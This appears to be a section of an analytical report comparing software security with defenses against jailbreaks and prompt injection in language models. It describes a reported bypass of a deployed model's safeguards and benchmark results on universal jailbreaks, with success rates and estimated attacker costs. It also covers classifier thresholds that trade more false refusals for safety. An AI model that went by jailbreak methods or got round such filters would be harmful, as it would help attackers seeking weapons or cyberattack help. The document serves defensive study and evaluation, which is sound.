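The last limit makes a direct comparison with seL4 misleading, because seL4's developers proved that its code behaved as specified, which is a stronger result than showing that it can't crash. But AI-written proofs also cover more than crashes. OpenNET says Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression method, follows its published standard. In November 2026, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) described how Google DeepMind's AI agents had proved security properties of the code behind Signal, the messaging app, including that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages.

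Other work is extending the proofs to more common hardware. Chaudhuri and colleagues verified unmodified code for the ARM processors that most phones use. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reported a proof covering a complete x86 program. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used.

A proof covers only what its specification and its model of the machine include. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes fuzzing a version of zlib that its developers had verified with Lean, a proof checker. In 105 million runs, the fuzzer found no memory errors in the program itself, but it found two bugs that the proof didn't cover. One was a buffer overflow in the unverified software that Lean programs need in order to run.

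### Which kind of understanding mattered

Nobody understands all of Android, and none of these protections requires anyone to. A compiler can add canaries to a program that nobody on the team has read. This supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument that safety can improve even when nobody can explain the whole system.

However, the designers of these protections understood the machine precisely. Engineers had built the processor and documented its rules, so security researchers could explain step by step how an overflow lets an attacker take control. Each defense blocks a particular step of the attack. Without that explanation, defenders could have collected malicious inputs and trained a filter to recognize similar ones, but they would have had no reason to put a secret number next to a return address. Amodei hopes to block whole groups of jailbreaks in a similar way, by looking inside models.

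The strongest guarantees required the most knowledge. Adding a canary requires knowing where the return address is. Rust needs a complete set of rules for which parts of a program can use a piece of memory, and when. The library proofs needed an exact model of the processor's instructions and a detailed argument about each program.

Defenders could protect software without understanding the whole program, but they relied heavily on understanding the mechanism behind each class of attack. Both sides of the jailbreak debate can therefore cite software security, depending on which kind of understanding they mean.

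Language models have no well-understood equivalent of the return address. The refusal direction may be the closest, since many jailbreaks affect it. But engineers designed the return address and know what the processor does with it, whereas researchers found the refusal direction by experiment and later found other directions that also control refusal.

No person will read the 180 million lines of the recent proofs. People instead have to trust the checker, the specification and the model of the machine, which are much shorter. For Signal's code, Chaudhuri and colleagues put the specifications and machine model at about 26,000 lines, compared with 6.5 million lines of proof. A machine-checked explanation therefore doesn't have to be short enough for a person to grasp, which weakens Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection to explaining large models. It's still unclear whether AI could write such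 an explanation of a chatbot's resistance to jailbreaks, since Gross and colleagues had trouble getting strong guarantees from short proofs even for tiny networks.

### Where language models differ

In software, the best repairs enforce a boundary that already exists. Processors and databases treat instructions and data differently, so a defender can prevent them from treating data as instructions. David C argued in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases, is dangerous because it leads people to expect the same kind of repair. Language models have no boundary between instructions and data. Developers can mark some text as data or train a model to give it less authority, but the underlying system doesn't enforce the distinction.

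David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its powers for them. Ordinary software of this kind can be repaired, but David C considers language models inherently confusable and advises limiting a model's powers to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant reading an email from a stranger should then be able to do no more than the stranger could.

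Researchers first described SQL injection attacks in the 1990s, but the attacks peaked only around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites. They are now rare because a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software.

A boundary between instructions and data would not stop jailbreaks, because they come from the user. The defender has to judge what a request means, and that judgment has no exact specification. A proof checker can work with the statement "the program never writes outside its buffer", which is the same for a game and a banking app. Whether an answer about chemistry is harmful depends on its detail, on what the user already knows and on what they plan to do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, observe that as AI makes proofs easier to produce,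 the hard part of verification becomes writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions. For jailbreaks, that would be the hard part even if proofs took no effort. Anthropic's plain-language constitutions for its classifiers guide their training but are far too vague to serve as formal specifications.

Patches are also less reliable for AI models than for ordinary software. Once a programmer has added the length check to the example, no name can reach the return address, which can be proved in a sentence. A developer who trains a model to refuse a newly discovered jailbreak gets no such guarantee. The training adjusts many weights slightly, so it may miss a reworded version of the attack or cause new false refusals, as Park and colleagues' repair of the verb-tense weakness did. Blocking known phrases works no better because, as David C points out, there are endless ways to rephrase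 an attack.

AI companies have an advantage over most software makers because they run their most capable models on their own servers, where they can watch for repeated jailbreak attempts and update the safeguards for everyone at once. Android's patch window is 90 days, while Anthropic planned to fix simple weaknesses in its classifiers within ten. Developers of open-weight models lack this advantage because they can't recall or repair copies that people have already downloaded.

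## The Fable 5 suspension and the 2026 tests of deployed safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its newest model from all users after the US government restricted it over a reported jailbreak. Anthropic then repaired the model's safeguards. Several outside groups also tested the safeguards of leading companies' models that year, so their results can be compared with what the developers report.

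### The bypass and the export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems. Anthropic released separate versions because the model is better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws.

On 12 June, the government placed both versions under export controls, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both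 versions for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The order implies that officials considered the bypass serious enough to restrict a model already in public use. F5's *Adversarial tales* recounts that Anthropic disagreed, arguing that every deployed model has narrow jailbreaks of this kind and that one should not be grounds for a recall. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

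That comparison is good evidence that the researchers' results were not dangerous in themselves. It doesn't show how much further a skilled attacker could have taken the technique, though Anthropic says the technique gave access to only one borderline kind of task. The security expert Katie Moussouris, whom Willison (2026) quotes, also played down the bypass. She said the researchers had asked for ordinary bug fixing and then turned the results into test scripts partly by hand.

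The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the repair. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment is hard to reconcile with the decision to restrict the model.

A separate claim by Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, added to the confusion. Shortly after the launch, Pliny announced that they had got Fable 5 to give useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safeguards. The security company 0DIN nevertheless blamed the suspension on this claim in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*. Anthropic's account is more likely to be right, since it spent two weeks reviewing the Amazon report with the government.

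0DIN had also been testing Claude models against its own catalog of jailbreaks. It found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so 11 is a minimum.

### The repair and its cost in false refusals

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behavior described in the Amazon report. When it blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only that technique.

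Anthropic has not said whether the new classifier uses the model's activations. It describes its classifiers only as smaller AI systems that detect harmful requests and outputs, which could be text filters, probes that read activations, or both. It had already introduced probes for cyber misuse with Opus 4.6 in February. In its account of the repair, Anthropic doesn't mention tracing how the bypass worked inside Fable 5, and developers can train a classifier from examples without doing so.

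The new classifier blocks more of the harmless requests that come up during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 already had an unusually wide safety margin, Anthropic's term for the harmless or low-risk requests it deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through.

Suppose a classifier scores every request from 0 to 1, and the system blocks anything above 0.7. It wrongly blocks 20 of 10,000 harmless requests and misses 10 of 100 harmful ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 might reduce the missed attacks to 1 but increase the false refusals to 100, from 0.2% of harmless requests to 1%. The lower threshold also adds a safety margin, so a jailbreak that slightly lowers a request's score may unblock only requests that were fairly safe to begin with. Anthropic says the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this kind.

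After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should block, including all requests for things like ransomware or attacks on power systems. The classifiers should also block work that professionals do every day but criminals do too, such as breaking into a network to test its security. Simpler tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find, fall partly inside the safety margin. Ordinary debugging should be allowed.

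Anthropic says a legitimate break-in differs from a criminal one in who is doing the work and who authorized it. A model usually can't verify either from the conversation, so a better understanding of its internals would not remove these false refusals. Anthropic expects to keep blocking such work until it has better ways to give access only to people it has checked.

### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

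The government and Anthropic had no common scale for deciding how serious the Amazon bypass was. Anthropic therefore drafted one for cybersecurity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Weaker models or public tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
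| Breadth | How many attack tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work | It is already public |

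The four scores add up to a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Developers can raise the level but not lower it. For example, they can raise it if the jailbreak exploits a basic capability of the model and would take a long time to fix.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 and the scoring stops. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have scored high if the model had used it to find the flaw before anyone else, but it would score zero for finding the flaw today, because every security scanner detects it.

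On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score at or near zero for capability gain, since much weaker models could do the same work. But the scale measures that gain against other available models, so if one company releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of every similar model score as less severe, even though the public is no safer.

By November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities. The Forum's system grades a jailbreak by the capability it adds, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. These criteria closely match three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft.

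### Reporting jailbreaks

A severity scale helps only if developers hear about jailbreaks, and outside researchers often have no safe way to report them, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with formal programs for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both required participants to sign agreements that could stop them from discussing a jailbreak even after the company had fixed it. It was unclear whether someone who found a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models could warn the other companies.

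Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply.

Google has said that a disclosure program is the wrong tool for such problems because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Peng and colleagues' work on rapid response supports this for known types of attack.

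After the suspension, Anthropic opened a program through which anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing a nondisclosure agreement. It pays nothing, but researchers can publish their findings once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar programs at every developer and for every serious kind of harm. They also ask developers to publish their rules for grading jailbreaks and let an independent expert hear appeals, since a company has a reason to play down jailbreaks of its own model.

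In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modeled on the center that has coordinated software vulnerability reports since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak, warn all affected companies and the government, and give the companies a limited time to fix it before the researcher publishes. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the government to do part of this work. It recommends a central office to receive reports and judge their severity, and monthly meetings between developers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency.

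### FAR.AI's test of four companies' models

Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sometimes for their developers before release. In July 2026, it published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compares how well four companies' leading models resist widely available jailbreaks. The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, of which the team tried 1,000 at random and another 500 chosen by one experienced tester.

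The requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half of the requests in each domain were technical questions with little legitimate use, which outside specialists had reviewed, and the other half were more general but plainly harmful.

Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested in three stages. A combination first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. The team tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

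| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of each one found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |

The table counts a jailbreak if it was universal in at least one domain. More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations met that standard against Grok 4.5, although the expert had not tailored them to any particular model. In biology, however, random search found no universal jailbreaks for any of the four models. Expert guidance found none for Grok 4.5, though it had found ten for the earlier Grok 4.3.

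The counts are probably too low. The team used a language model to judge the answers and checked it against human labels on 600 of them. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but missed 23.6% of the real successes. If it made these errors equally often on every request, a jailbreak that really worked on 90% of requests would score about

0.9 × 76.4% + 0.1 × 2.3% ≈ 69%,

which is below the 75% needed to count as universal.

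### What the cost estimates mean

Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of an attack in two ways. The figures in the table divide the total spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten slight variations on the same idea are worth little more than one. The team therefore also estimated what an attacker would spend, on average, before finding the first. This attacker tries each combination on 8 requests, then tests the promising ones on 103 to be confident that they work reliably. The cost is roughly

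*c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × *N* × *r*,

where *c* is the price of one attempt, *s* is the share of combinations that pass the quick test, *N* is the average number of combinations the attacker tries before one passes both tests, and *r* corrects for near-duplicates.

For example, suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, one combination in five passes the quick test, one in 50 passes both, and *r* is 2. The attacker makes 8 + 0.2 × 95 = 27 attempts per combination on average, so the expected cost is $0.02 × 27 × 50 × 2 = $54.

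Outside biology, this estimate ranged from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The domain that looks weakest can differ between the two methods. Cyber was Grok's cheapest domain by average cost, at $24, but it had the highest expected cost of finding a first jailbreak among the four domains where the search had found any.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's shorter account, says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every domain tested. The full results don't support this, because $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and no jailbreak was universal in biology.

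FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using its methods would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. The team calculated this lower limit by assuming the highest success rate statistically compatible with finding none. It got the same figure for Grok and Gemini in biology, so the figure mostly reflects the size of the test and cannot be used to rank the models that passed.

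The success rate could also be as high as about 3 in 1,000, even though none of the 1,000 random combinations worked. At that rate, at least 300,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations would work.

### Adaptive attacks and the advice to monitor internals

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. It says these can be particularly effective against the most robust models, but would have cost too much to run for so many combinations. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave said the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. Failing it is therefore strong evidence of poor protection, but passing it is only weak evidence of robustness.

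GPT-5.6 Sol was soon an example of this. By 3 August, less than three weeks after FAR.AI's final round of testing, Barton-Cooper and Gleave had reported that someone had found a universal jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks.

FAR.AI advises developers to check a model at several points. They can monitor the user's input, the model's activations, its final output, and its written reasoning, which may reveal harmful plans before the answer does. Like Anthropic, Timm and colleagues argue that monitors on activations can be harder to get around than text filters. They also recommend training models to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and testing combinations of jailbreaks instead of one at a time.

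The leaderboard can't show how much monitoring activations helps, because the four systems differ in their training, filters, monitoring and probably much else, and their developers don't publish all of it. Timm and colleagues attribute the two strongest systems' results to more than a year of work on layered defenses, which Anthropic and OpenAI had both put into products by July 2025. Google has also put probes for cyber misuse into public versions of Gemini, yet random search found universal cyber jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If that version had the probes, they didn't prevent these jailbreaks.

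### Other tests of deployed models

The UK AI Security Institute gives its experts time to adapt their attacks, and they have broken every system they tested. Davies added in *State of Jailbreaks* that dedicated engineering had made this much harder. The institute's findings don't contradict FAR.AI's, because a system can resist 1,500 prepared attacks and still fail against an expert who spends a day studying its responses.

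Some universal jailbreaks also work on several models. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, a researcher's account on LessWrong, describes one that began with an experiment in September 2025. An attacker with such a method can skip most of the effort the institute measured.

Other tests used lower thresholds than FAR.AI's. In July 2026, Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation. No model resisted every attempt, and success rates reached 88%, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026).

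The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran covert tests in spring 2026, before the release of Fable 5. The two test scenarios were an improvised bomb and an attack on the electrical grid. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that testers got a plan from each chatbot in under 12 hours. Getting one feasible plan is much easier than finding a method that works on 75% of requests, but one plan may be all a particular attacker needs.

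The security company Gray Swan publishes the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For models released in November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists these rates:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker asking about biological weapons would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 on Gemini 4 Neon. In Gray Swan's public contest that month, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The same calculation gives 231 attempts for the first and 6 for the second. A patient attacker could make 231 attempts in a few days if the provider didn't close the account, but one success is far from a universal jailbreak.

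Refusal rates for plain requests are almost useless for judging this kind of robustness. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report that the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests and on up to 99.4% when they used a jailbreak.

Most of these tests also leave out false refusals. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tried to correct for this in the Safety Index it launched on 1 December 2026. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless ones it answers, and gives refusals more weight. One of its five parts tests whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques.

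The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, which makes the correct answer easier to define. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' services but runs open-weight models without outside filters, because an attacker who downloads a model can leave the filters off. A low score for an open-weight model may therefore reflect the missing filters as well as weaker refusal training.

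### A controlled test of combined layers

Comparisons between commercial systems can't show which layer stops attacks, because outsiders can't switch layers on and off. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) switched layers on and off using defenses that anyone can add to a model. They evaluated 19 attacks and 15 defenses, including filters on the prompt, changes to the prompt's wording and filters on the answer. None of the defenses reads the activations of the model it protects.

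Luo and Han gave similar attacks the same number of queries and counted a harmful request as answered if any attempt within that limit worked. For each defense, they averaged the percentage reductions in the attacks' success rates. A defense that cut one attack's success rate from 80% to 8% (a 90% reduction) and another's from 40% to 10% (a 75% reduction) would average 82.5%.

They first compared the defenses on two old models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which were easy to jailbreak without protection. They used three newer models to measure how the defenses affected ordinary answers.

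| Defense | Average reduction in attack success | Change in quality of ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best single filter on the prompt | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Best single filter on the answer | 70.8% | −6.8% |
| Two filters on the prompt | 82.3% | −7.0% |
| Two filters on the answer | 83.7% | −7.4% |
| Both pairs of filters together | 94.6% | −7.8% |
| Two filters on the prompt, a change to its wording and three filters on the answer | 97.4% | −9.2% |

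Combining the two pairs cut the attacks that got through by about two-thirds compared with either pair alone, and made ordinary answers only slightly worse. The filters on the prompt reduced attack success to 17.7% of its original level, and those on the answer reduced it to 16.3%. If their failures were unrelated, the combination would have reduced it to about 0.177 × 0.163, or 2.9%. The actual figure was 5.4%, so an attack that got past one pair was more likely than average to get past the other. This is a rough comparison, because the percentages are averages over five different attacks.

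Luo and Han then tested their recommended combinations on two small models from 2026, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The two pairs of filters reduced attack success by 92.3% and 96.1%. A cheaper combination of two filters on the prompt alone reduced it by 90.4% and 84.8%.

The stronger protection brought more false refusals. Without the added defenses, neither model refused any of 250 harmless prompts. The cheaper combination blocked 3 on each model, while the two pairs blocked 20 on GPT-5.4 mini and 18 on Gemini. Many of these prompts were written to sound harmful, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use.

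The experiment shows that layers that use only text can make a model considerably more robust against known attacks, but not how well they would work against adaptive ones. Every attack used a single message, and Luo and Han chose the attacks by how well they worked on undefended models. They also left out the most capable commercial models, whose built-in safeguards had already stopped nearly all of these attacks in trial runs.

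Because the filters' failures overlap, developers have a reason to add a different kind of layer. A probe is an obvious candidate because it complemented a text classifier well in the stored-exchange experiment on Claude. Adding a probe to the CASCADE combinations while keeping the false refusal rate the same would test whether that advantage holds for other models and attacks.
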